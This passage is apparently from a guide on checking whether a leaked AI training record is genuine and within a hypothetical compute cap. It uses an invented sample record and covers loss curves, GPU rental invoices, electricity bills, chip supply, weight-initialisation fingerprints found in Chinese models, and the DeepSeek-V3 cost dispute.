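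These comparisons need at least one smaller run. Runs from the same developer would be best, because they would share its data, tokeniser and model design. The checker could also use them to refit the coefficients in DeepMind's formula for this developer. The predicted final loss would then be much more reliable than 1.82 or 1.89, although it would still be an extrapolation. Without smaller runs, the checker can still test the curve's first point, the rough level of its last point and whether it bends when the learning rate changes.

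A checker could also train a small reference model. With 100 million parameters and the sample record's 40 tokens per parameter, it would need 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which an H100 could do in under two hours at the speed Meta reported. But the source would have to supply enough of the configuration and data to copy. The sample record's model is also about 100 times the size of the largest Celerity model. If the results didn't match, the checker wouldn't know whether the record or the reference was wrong. A match wouldn't rule out a relabelled curve from another real run.

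### Noise and spikes

The raw loss fluctuates between steps because each batch contains different text. This noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large should be about half as noisy. If the average loss varied by 0.4 between sequences, the loss for a batch of 2,048 sequences would vary by about 0.009 around the trend. Meta raised the batch size during the Llama 3 run, and the loss curve from such a run should become less noisy after each increase. The batch size in the sample record is fixed, so a sudden change in noise would need another cause, such as a new mixture of data.

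The checker should ask for the raw values, because people often smooth loss curves before sharing them. Bergsma and colleagues averaged over 100 steps for their comparisons, which would reduce a scatter of 0.009 to about 0.001 if the noise at each step were independent. Noise that small would not hide the 0.018 difference in loss that half the sample record's data makes. But nobody outside the developer knows the tokeniser, data and coefficients well enough to say where the curve should have ended.

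Two models' loss curves can also share noise. If the developer trained both models on the same batches in the same order, an unusually difficult batch should raise both losses at the same step. A forger who added random noise to each curve separately would not reproduce these shared rises. However, many developers change the batch order or batch size between models, so a lack of shared rises does not prove forgery.

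Spikes are larger, sudden rises in loss, after which the curve usually returns to its earlier path. The number of spikes is a poor guide to whether a record is genuine, since Meta's run had few. The engineers' response to a spike is more useful. As Bergsma and colleagues note, deciding whether a run has recovered is still a matter of judgement, and engineers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint. If they did, the new stretch of the curve should begin at the loss the model had at that checkpoint.

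### Infer the compute from benchmark scores

A source may also send the model's results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a checker can plot the scores of known models against their training compute and use the plot to estimate the new model's compute from its score. This works fairly well within a family of models trained in the same way. For a model from an unknown developer, the estimate can easily be wrong by more than the gap between the sample record and the cap.

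Better methods let developers reach the same score with less compute. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Celerity reached about the same accuracy as BTLM, an earlier open model, with 75% less compute. Estimating Celerity's compute from BTLM's would have given four times the true figure. An error of that size would make a run just under the 10^25 FLOP cap look like the one in the sample record.

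Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, weakens the link further because the small model benefits from computation outside its own training run. Bergsma and colleagues left out the larger model's share when they compared Celerity with distilled models, and note that including it would have made Celerity look better. If a record describes only the small model's run, a high score would reflect compute that was spent elsewhere, perhaps by another company.

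Later training can raise a score too. Bergsma and colleagues write that most language models now finish pre-training on material that includes the practice questions published with benchmarks. Post-training can raise the score further, using either a little compute or a lot. Erben and colleagues warn that the connection between pre-training compute and capability has weakened for such reasons. They also point to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do better by using more computation on each answer. Two scores are comparable only if the models were allowed similar amounts of computation per answer.

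All of these effects let a model score higher than its pre-training compute would suggest, so a high score is poor evidence that the developer broke the cap. A low score is more informative. If the sample record lists 65 times as much compute as Chinchilla used, but the model scored no higher than Chinchilla's 67.5% on MMLU, the developer must have wasted most of that compute or the record must overstate it. The checker would first need to know whether the score came from the finished model or an early checkpoint.

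## Check invoices against prices, supply and the other party's books

The sample record's invoice lists only a total, $62.9 million. Dividing that by the 31.5 million GPU-hours implied by the configuration and the log gives $2.00 per GPU-hour, to within a fifth of a cent. A checker can compare this price with market prices in early 2025, then look for the same transaction in the accounts of whoever supplied the chips.

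### Turn the money into GPU-hours

GPU-hours = (invoice total − other charges) ÷ price per GPU-hour

The other charges include storage, support and tax. Dividing the GPU-hours by the length of the run in hours gives the number of chips. If the invoice doesn't state the price, the checker needs a market price for the right chip, date and contract length.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a history of H100 rental prices. Its price ranges cover the middle half of the market, so a price slightly outside them is not unusual.

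| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | On demand, per GPU-hour | Sample record's GPU-hours (invented) at the one-year price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | not listed | $79–98 million |
| Late 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $60–66 million |
| Early 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.70–3.00 | $57–66 million |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $46–61 million |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out | $63–85 million |

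A price of $2 fits a one-year contract signed in late 2024 or early 2025, but is too low for chips rented on demand. That casts doubt on the sample record, because its run lasted only 80 days. Renting 16,384 chips for a year at $2 would cost $287 million. Providers typically want 25% of a one-year contract in advance. That would be $72 million, which is more than the sample invoice's total.

An accountant might have charged the run its share of a longer contract. In that case the $62.9 million is an internal cost figure and should differ from the provider's bills, which would probably be monthly and would include any spare servers the developer kept in case of breakdowns. A rate of exactly $2.00 per GPU-hour leaves no room for spares, storage or refunds for faulty machines. Someone would get the same total by multiplying the GPU-hours by a round number.

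When checking a GPU rental price, the date of the contract matters more than the date of the run. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some customers were renewing H100 rentals in early 2026 at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that by November, customers were paying up to twice their original rate to renew multi-year rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100. Two genuine invoices for the same month could therefore show very different prices.

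Most large customers negotiate privately, so advertised prices are a poor guide to what they pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A forger without access to real contracts is more likely to find the advertised price than the negotiated one.

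Rents for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, varied even more. In late November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the hourly price at $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. Another tracker listed the B300 at $7.19, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a blog post drawing on other outlets' reporting. SpaceX was offering Blackwell chips at $10 to $12 an hour for immediate use but about $5 for early 2027, according to ITHome's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). An invoice from that month for $10 million of Blackwell time could therefore represent between 0.8 million and 2 million GPU-hours.

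Even for early 2025, the total on an invoice is only a loose test of the compute. At prices between $1.80 and $3.00 per H100-hour, $62.9 million would buy 21 to 35 million H100-hours, and the sample record's training compute would require an MFU of 31 to 51%. The total is more useful for checking whether a bill meets the minimum cost of a run. At $1.80 per hour and an MFU of 60%, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $8.4 million, so a complete bill for $3 million could not cover a run above the hypothetical cap on H100s at those prices.

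### Work out which costs the figure covers

"The cost of training" can refer to several different amounts, and a checker who compares two different ones may reject a genuine record. The estimates below assume that an H100 costs $30,000 to buy and lasts six years, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American industrial average at the time.

| What the figure covers | Estimate for the sample record (invented) |
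|---|---|
| Renting the chips for the 80 days at $2 per hour | $62.9 million |
| Renting them for a full year at $2 per hour | $287 million |
| Buying the chips, without servers or network | $492 million |
| The 80-day share of that purchase | $18 million |
| Electricity, for 31 to 44 GWh | $2.5–3.5 million |

None of these figures includes failed runs, experiments or staff. The Apertus project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, 50% more than the main run of its larger model used, so the bill for a whole project can be well above the cost of its final run. Two hundred staff at an assumed $500,000 a year each would add $22 million over 80 days. Much of the dispute over DeepSeek-V3's cost came from comparing a price for the final training run with spending on everything else.

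The same assumptions give a rough lower limit for rents. The chip alone costs 57 cents for each hour of its six-year life, and electricity adds 8 to 11 cents. A provider charging less than about 65 cents an hour would lose money before paying for servers, buildings or staff. It might still charge less to win a customer or fill idle machines, but an invoice at 30 cents an hour would need an explanation.

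### Read the electricity bill

An electricity bill can be checked the same way, using kilowatt-hours instead of GPU-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the sample record's 9 GWh would cost $720,000. A $3 million bill would fit the run but contradict the 9 GWh, because it would imply a price of 33 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Large customers often pay a second charge based on their highest power draw during the month. If the bill lists that peak, the checker can compare it with the average, and the two should be close because a training run draws power steadily. If a bill showed the sample record's 9 GWh, which is an average of 4.7 MW, but a peak of 20 MW, that would suggest that the cluster was busy for only part of that time or that the reading is incomplete.

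A company that rents chips by the GPU-hour normally pays for electricity as part of the rent, and the data centre's operator gets the utility bill. If the source has both a rental invoice and a power reading, it's also worth asking why. Some large customers do get power readings or pay for electricity separately, but this should be in their contract.

### Check whether the developer could have got the chips

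An invoice can list a realistic price for chips that the developer could not have obtained. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales of each type of chip from financial reports, analysts' estimates and news coverage. According to Epoch AI, H100 sales grew sharply in 2023, and Blackwell sales did so in early to mid-2025. If the sample record had named 16,384 Blackwell B200s in January 2025, the developer would have needed a large share of the earliest deliveries.

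*Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Nvidia made chips equivalent to about a million H100s in 2023, and cites estimates that Microsoft and Meta received about 150,000 H100s each. The sample record's cluster is less than 2% of that year's production. A record in which a little-known company had 300,000 H100s at the end of 2023 would be hard to believe, because that is about as many as Microsoft and Meta received together.

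Global supply is a much weaker limit for later runs. By January 2026, total capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Comparing a run with the compute available to its developer is a better check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of the compute each leading developer uses, which can differ from what it owns. If a run would have needed more than the developer's estimated total, either the record or the estimate is wrong. The estimates rely on incomplete public information, so a small excess is only weak evidence against the record.

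Waiting times for chips can rule out some invoice dates. Before late 2025, providers had plenty of unused chips and competed for customers, so a developer could plausibly have rented 16,384 H100s in January 2025. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s, and that customers had already booked all capacity due to open before August or September. A March 2026 order for 16,384 H100s with delivery the following week would be very suspicious unless the developer had reserved the chips long before.

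Export rules have limited what Nvidia could openly sell to China. Epoch says Nvidia could legally export chips designed for that market from late 2022 to October 2023, and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. An invoice from Nvidia for one of those chips, shipped to a Chinese customer in December 2023, would be suspect. The rules have changed since, and Observer reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so a checker needs the rule that applied on the invoice date. A banned sale may still have happened through smugglers.

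### Match the order, the delivery and the invoice

Company accountants guard against false bills with a standard check called the three-way match. Before paying a supplier, they compare the purchase order, which lists what the company ordered, with the delivery record, which lists what arrived, and the invoice, which lists what the supplier is charging for. The quantities and prices should agree on all three. An invoice for 16,384 chips fails the check if the warehouse received 8,000.

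Renting chips leaves similar documents, with a contract in place of the purchase order and the provider's record of when it handed over each server in place of the delivery record. For the sample record, the contract should cover at least 16,384 H100s from 6 January 2025, the provider's usage data should show them running until late March, and the invoices should charge for the same machines. The developer's bank statement should show the payments. A forger could invent all of these, but each document adds dates, names and serial numbers that have to agree with the others.

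A checker learns more by comparing an invoice with documents that the source did not supply. Every genuine sale also appears as income in the seller's books. The seller will usually have paid tax on it, and may have borrowed money against the contract. A forger working alone can't add a $62.9 million sale to another company's accounts. The checker should ask the seller to confirm the contract, using contact details from an independent source, since a forged invoice may carry the forger's own telephone number.

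A sale this large can be visible even without the provider's help. American listed companies have to disclose when one customer accounts for 10% or more of their revenue, so $62.9 million would stand out at a small provider, though not at Amazon or Microsoft. Lenders' records can help too. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) summarizes Chinese filings in which a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, linked to a site in Shanghai, served as security for a $14 million loan. A lender's claim on a rack shows that someone said it existed, which is useful when the owner denies having it, but it doesn't show what the chips were doing.

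If the provider has no record of the rental, the invoice is probably false, unless the provider has reasons to hide the deal. But when asked, the provider may warn the developer and put a genuine source at risk. An overseer with legal powers could reduce that risk by requesting records of all large rentals from the period instead of asking about one.

### What a study of accounting fraud found

Accounting researchers have tested a similar idea on real companies. In *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009) asked whether companies that invent revenue also manage to fake the physical growth that should go with it. They took companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had charged with overstating annual revenue and paired each with an honest competitor. Then they compared revenue growth with growth in measures such as floor space or the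 number of shops, from the year before the fraud to its first year.

Revenue and physical capacity grew at more similar rates at the honest companies than at the fraudulent ones. NC State's *Failing The Sniff Test*, a university summary of the research, puts the gap between revenue growth and staff growth at about 4% for honest companies and 20% for fraudulent ones. That comparison covered 110 companies of each kind, with frauds from 1994 to 2002, while the comparison for other measures covered 50 of each. The gap still helped to separate the two groups after the researchers allowed for other known signs of fraud.

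The sample record has the same pattern. Its invoice matches its GPU-hours exactly, but its electricity use, which is harder to fake at a real site, is far too low. Journal of Accountancy's *Nonfinancial measures when performing audits* quotes Brazel's explanation for the accounting cases, which is that people who manipulate revenue don't also change the non-financial figures to hide it.

The 4% and 20% figures can't serve as thresholds for training records. The companies in the study were real businesses whose staff and buildings limited what they could claim, but someone forging a training record can invent the physical figures too. The lesson applies best when the physical figure comes from outside the record, such as from a utility's meter or a provider's server list. The study also included only frauds that regulators had caught, which may have been the clumsier ones.

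A checker who has the right figures may still fail to compare them. In *Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures*, Brazel, Jones and Prawitt (2014) found that knowing a company had a high risk of fraud did not by itself make auditors give more thought to such inconsistencies, but auditors did react appropriately when a prompt drew their attention to them. A checker should therefore work from a written list that pairs each invoice with the GPU-hours, chips and electricity it should match.

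### Deals that leave no ordinary invoice

A developer that uses its own chips may have no rental invoice. Google designs its own processors, so a run there could leave manufacturing orders and internal cost reports but no purchase from Nvidia. The market price of an H100-hour would be little help in checking those reports. Discounts also make market prices a weaker check. A cloud company that has invested in a developer may charge it far less than other customers, or accept payment in shares, and neither company has to publish the terms.

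When compute is resold, a genuine invoice can fail to match the cluster provider's books. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which one of the largest cloud companies rents a cluster from a smaller provider and resells the capacity to an AI developer. The smaller provider's books would show the cloud company as the customer, and the developer's name might not appear. SemiAnalysis has also heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting them. The checker would have to trace the chips through each contract and compare GPU-hours rather than prices at every stage, because each reseller may add a margin.

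The chain may also cross borders, and an overseer in one country may have no right to see records in another. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports, for example, that Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace through accounts. According to Freedom Bunker, smugglers typically buy systems legally in one country and divert them to China, so the manufacturer records an ordinary sale to another buyer. The price can also mislead a checker. Resellers in China were asking about $3 million for a server with eight B300s in late 2026, according to the same post, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. At American prices, a $3 million invoice would appear to cover 20 to 31 chips instead of eight.

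## If the model itself is available, compare the record with its weights

A model's weights provide a better test of a training record than more documents would. Token counts and invoice totals are easy to fake, but producing 400 billion numbers that predict text well requires training a model or copying one. The chip that generated the model's starting values can also leave a pattern in the finished weights, which could be useful if smuggled chips are missing from honest accounts. A source is unlikely to have taken the weights from the developer, but the developer may have published them, and an overseer with legal powers could demand them.

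### Start with the size, the shape and the loss

The sample record's 400 billion parameters should fill about 800 GB at 2 bytes each. The checker can read the dimensions of every matrix from the files and compare the layers, widths and vocabulary size with the configuration. The checker can then run the model on text like its training data and compare the loss with the last point of the leaked loss curve. If the files held only random numbers, the loss would be no better than an untrained model's.

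These tests can show that a model of the stated size exists and works, but the final loss is too rough a measure to show whether its training exceeded the cap.

The weights could also come from another developer's model. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which is only about 1% larger than the model in the sample record. A forger could train it slightly further, which would change most of its weights, and present the result as the product of a secret run. *AWM* (2025) describes a test for this kind of copying that compares two models' weight matrices. The test separated related from unrelated pairs without a mistake on 150 pairs of models. But a perfect score on 150 unrelated pairs would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, and only some of these pairs were unrelated.

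### How a chip marks the starting values

Before training begins, software fills the weights with small random numbers, a step called initialisation. A generator produces these numbers from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequences. A GPU splits the work among many threads, which are small tasks that run at once. Thread 1 fills the first position in a matrix, thread 2 fills the second, and so on. Once every thread has filled a position, thread 1 fills the next free one.

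The number of threads depends on the chip. PyTorch, the software that most developers use, assigns 2,048 threads to each of a GPU's processing units when it fills a large matrix, according to Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*. Thread 1's numbers therefore land in different places on different chips:

| Nvidia chips | Processing units | Threads | Positions of thread 1's first three numbers |
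|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | 1; 270,337; 540,673 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | 1; 303,105; 606,209 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | 1; 311,297; 622,593 |

With the same seed, an H100 and a B200 would agree on the first 270,336 positions of a matrix and then diverge.

Researchers working on a different problem had already run into this effect. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that five kinds of GPU produced identical lists of random numbers from the same seed when the lists had up to 40,960 entries. At 40,961, one chip differed from the rest. The paper calls it a T40, but it was probably Nvidia's T4, which has 40 processing units with 1,024 threads each, or 40,960 threads in total. Thread 1 would therefore have to supply the 40,961st number on its second turn.

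Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive. A vocabulary often includes reserved entries that never occur in the training text, and their rows in the model's tables can keep their original numbers exactly. Other weights may keep only a faint correlation with their starting values, but even a faint correlation is convincing when measured across enough weights. A correlation of r across n weights is about r × √n standard deviations above chance, so a correlation of 0.005 across 100 million weights would be 50 standard deviations above chance.

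*SeedPrints*, a 2026 conference paper, describes another lasting trace of the seed. Random starting weights make an untrained model slightly favour some predictions over others. In tests on models built like Llama and Qwen, the researchers could still detect this bias at every stage of training.

### Six Chinese models that match Blackwell

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used surviving traces of starting values to work out which chips several Chinese developers had used to initialise their models. He published the results on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the one that best reproduced the traces in each model, then tested that combination on weights he had kept out of the search. Six models from four companies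 matched Blackwell, which needs a US licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper.

| Developer | Last model listed as Hopper | Models that match Blackwell | Processing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | 148 |
| | | V4-Pro (April 2026) | 152 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | 152 |
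| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | 148 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | 152 |

The six models probably represent five training runs. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training.

DePue also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would still get 24 right in a row about one time in 20, so this alone does not rule out occasional mistakes. The strength of the individual matches is better evidence. The best of 6 trillion random results should be a little over 7 sigma, and DePue allowed for 8. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test he reported was 20 sigma.

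DePue then tried to reproduce some of the values on real chips. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that DePue found DeepSeek had used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash, so any difference in layout had to come from something else. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash. The Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) explains that, of the other 24 rows, 16 were closely correlated and training had partly changed 8. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values that DePue tested in V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

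The only other explanation DePue found is an AMD MI300X with some of its 304 processing units switched off. With 148 or 152 active, a real MI300X produced the same layouts as the Blackwell chips. AMD and Nvidia chips round some results differently, so DePue used rounding to tell them apart. Among 377 surviving values in V4-Flash on which the two makers' chips disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for them, since a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in this odd way, and the AMD chip also faces export restrictions.

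DePue recovered no pattern from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and he found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, which its developer, Meituan, says it trained on non-Nvidia chips. A missing pattern therefore does not show which hardware a developer used. Some models also contain more than one pattern. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on Hopper-era weights, but a small part of the model matches the B200 or B300.

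### What the pattern leaves open

The starting values show which kind of chip initialised a model, but not which chips trained it. Initialisation takes little time compared with training, so a developer could do it on one machine and train on thousands of others. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* blurred this distinction by saying that the patterns came from training on Blackwell, although it added that the developers might not have used Nvidia chips throughout. The weights don't prove DePue's inference that Blackwell also did the training, but the inference is reasonable, because it would be odd to initialise several models in a row on scarce, restricted chips and then train them all on something else.

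The weights also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether a company broke the law. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* raises the possibility that the companies rented the chips abroad, which appeared to be legal at the time. The US government has since said it will require data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

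People had made similar allegations for months without publishing technical evidence. In December 2025, The Information cited six people who said DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the secret data centres The Information described. On 23 February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that the official would not say how the government knew but expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips. In July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar allegation about Moonshot. DePue's results support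 the officials' claims about the type of chip but don't show whether DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia.

Other researchers have done only limited checks of DePue's work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, an article from Vietnam, reports his statement that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently confirmed the results, but he did not name them. It also reports that no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips, and that the public code lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* found no comment from the companies.

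DePue's estimates of how many chips each company used are much weaker than his identification of the chips. He took the usual estimate of training compute from active parameters and tokens, and assumed an MFU of 35% over two to three months for most of the runs. For DeepSeek-V3, this method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. But the published figures for the newer models disagree:

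| Source | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Five runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment Labs | 2,000–3,000 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,600–9,250 (sum of its best estimates) |
| *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* | 4,500 | 3,000 | about 12,000 |

Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* also gives about 12,000, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. According to The Vanguard, Unemployment Labs revised its report on 12 November, so the articles may draw on different versions. The Vanguard also reports that the group is not confident in the estimates, which depend on assumptions that nobody can test from the weights.

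### Apply the method to the sample record

The sample record lists H100s, so if the developer had published the model, its starting values should fit a chip with 132 processing units. A match would only weakly support the record, because the H200 and H800 give the same result and many other developers were using Hopper chips in early 2025. A fit to 148 units, the number for Blackwell chips, would cast doubt on the record because few developers had those chips by January 2025, though the developer might have initialised the model on a different machine.

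The seed could be more informative than the chip. Configuration files often list it, and the checker can test whether the listed seed reproduces surviving values in the weights. If a long, unusual seed reproduces them, the person who wrote the file probably saw the real configuration. A match with a common seed such as 42 would be much less convincing, because a forger could guess it. For a published model, a skilled forger could also recover the seed with a search like DePue's and put it in the file.

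### Re-run part of the training

A checker who has the training data and a series of checkpoints can load one checkpoint, train it on the recorded batches with the recorded settings, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the record is accurate, the two sets of weights should be nearly identical.

The training transcripts Shavit proposes would contain the materials for this test. To protect trade secrets, the developer would first give inspectors only a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so changing the file later would change the hash. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for the weights saved on each.

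When a checker tests a leaked record, the source should supply hashes of all the checkpoints before learning which ones the checker will use. Otherwise, a forger could invent one checkpoint, run a thousand real training steps from it and offer only that stretch. The first checkpoint should also be an untrained model that the checker can reproduce from the listed seed.

Suppose the developer in the sample record saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. All 1,000 checkpoints would take up about 5.6 million GB, which few sources could copy. Re-running one 1,000-step segment would take about 31,500 GPU-hours and cost about $63,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. At the original efficiency, it would take about ten days on 128 H100s, the number that held one copy of the model in the earlier memory calculation.

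The number of segments to test depends on how much of the record might be false:

chance of missing the fraud = (1 − share of segments that are false)^(segments tested)

If somebody had stretched a real run of 4.2 trillion tokens into the sample record, about 74% of the segments would be false. A checker who tested three at random would miss the fraud less than 2% of the time, at a cost of about $190,000. If only a tenth of the segments were false, the checker would need to test 29 for a 95% chance of finding a false one, which would cost about $1.8 million, or 3% of the sample invoice.

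Even an honest re-run may not match the record exactly. Computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. These tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. Engineers can set the software to add in a fixed order, and ByteDance's engineers reproduced earlier losses exactly after restarts, but results may still differ on another type of chip. A checker should therefore re-run the sample record on H100s and decide beforehand how large a difference to accept, bearing in mind that a wide tolerance makes cheating easier.

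Random numbers also cause problems during training. Some models use dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero at each step, and different chips would choose different values from the same seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solved this by generating the numbers in blocks of at most 40,960 and joining them, which gave the same result on all the chips tested. A developer would have to do this during the original run, because a checker can't add it afterwards.

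Researchers also found ways to spoof early proof-of-learning schemes, which tried to use such re-runs to show that somebody had really trained a model.

### Test whether the model saw the declared data

Re-running a segment shows whether the listed data leads from one checkpoint to the next, but it takes far more compute than testing the model's predictions. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of their methods relies on the fact that models tend to overfit temporarily to text they have just trained on, predicting it better than similar text they have never seen.

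To apply this to the sample record, a checker would measure the loss on a segment's declared text at the checkpoints before and after the segment, then do the same with similar text that the developer had not used. If the model trained on the declared text, the loss should fall further on that text than on the unused text. Testing 1,000 sequences of 8,192 tokens at both checkpoints would take about nine GPU-hours at the speed Meta reported, or roughly $18, because the test runs the model without training it.

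Choi and colleagues also describe a way for a developer to commit to a random seed before training, which makes it harder to pick a seed afterwards to fit a false account. In their experiments, their methods caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

The data test works best with checkpoints from throughout the run. The model's extra familiarity with early text may have faded by the end of training, so a checker with only the final weights might be able to confirm only the last part of the data. A forger who relabelled a published model could also pass the test by listing text that its real developer was known to have used. The test can show that a model was trained on a sample of the declared text, but it cannot by itself show that the developer trained on all 16 trillion tokens.

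## How often such checks have been right and wrong

Nobody tracks how often plausibility checks are right. The evidence comes from a few well-documented disputes and from experiments on invented data in other fields. The dispute most like the sample case concerns DeepSeek-V3, whose published training figures many people did not believe.

### The doubts about DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. The company listed the GPU-hours for each stage and converted them to dollars at an assumed rent of $2 per hour:

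| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, people began to suspect that the company had understated these figures. Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek reported for pre-training, and V3 outperformed that model on many benchmarks. Epoch AI noted that V3 also beat Llama 3 70B by a wide margin, although Meta's model used about twice the compute.

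Epoch checked the record soon afterwards. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which Epoch rounded to 3 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 12 times as much compute and nearly 12 times as many GPU-hours. DeepSeek's and Meta's chips each averaged about 342 trillion useful FLOP per second in these runs. V3 took fewer GPU-hours because it uses far fewer parameters for each token.

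The record is also internally consistent. DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days, which fits the company's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

Epoch put the MFU at about 23%, assuming that DeepSeek had the slower, expansion-card version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, disclosed that it had the faster version. The MFU is 17% when calculated with that version's FP8 peak of about 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, and 35% with its BF16 peak. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in FP8, so a checker who used the FP8 peak and treated the usual range of 20 to 60% as firm limits would have rejected the record.

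### A network estimate that nearly ruled the run out

DeepSeek spread the model's experts over 64 chips, so most tokens had to travel between chips in almost every layer. Epoch made a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the time this would take. Each token goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers, as a list of 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each, which adds up to about 10^20 bytes over 14.8 trillion tokens. If all of it crossed the network between servers at 50 GB per second per chip, sending the tokens to their experts would take more than 11 days.

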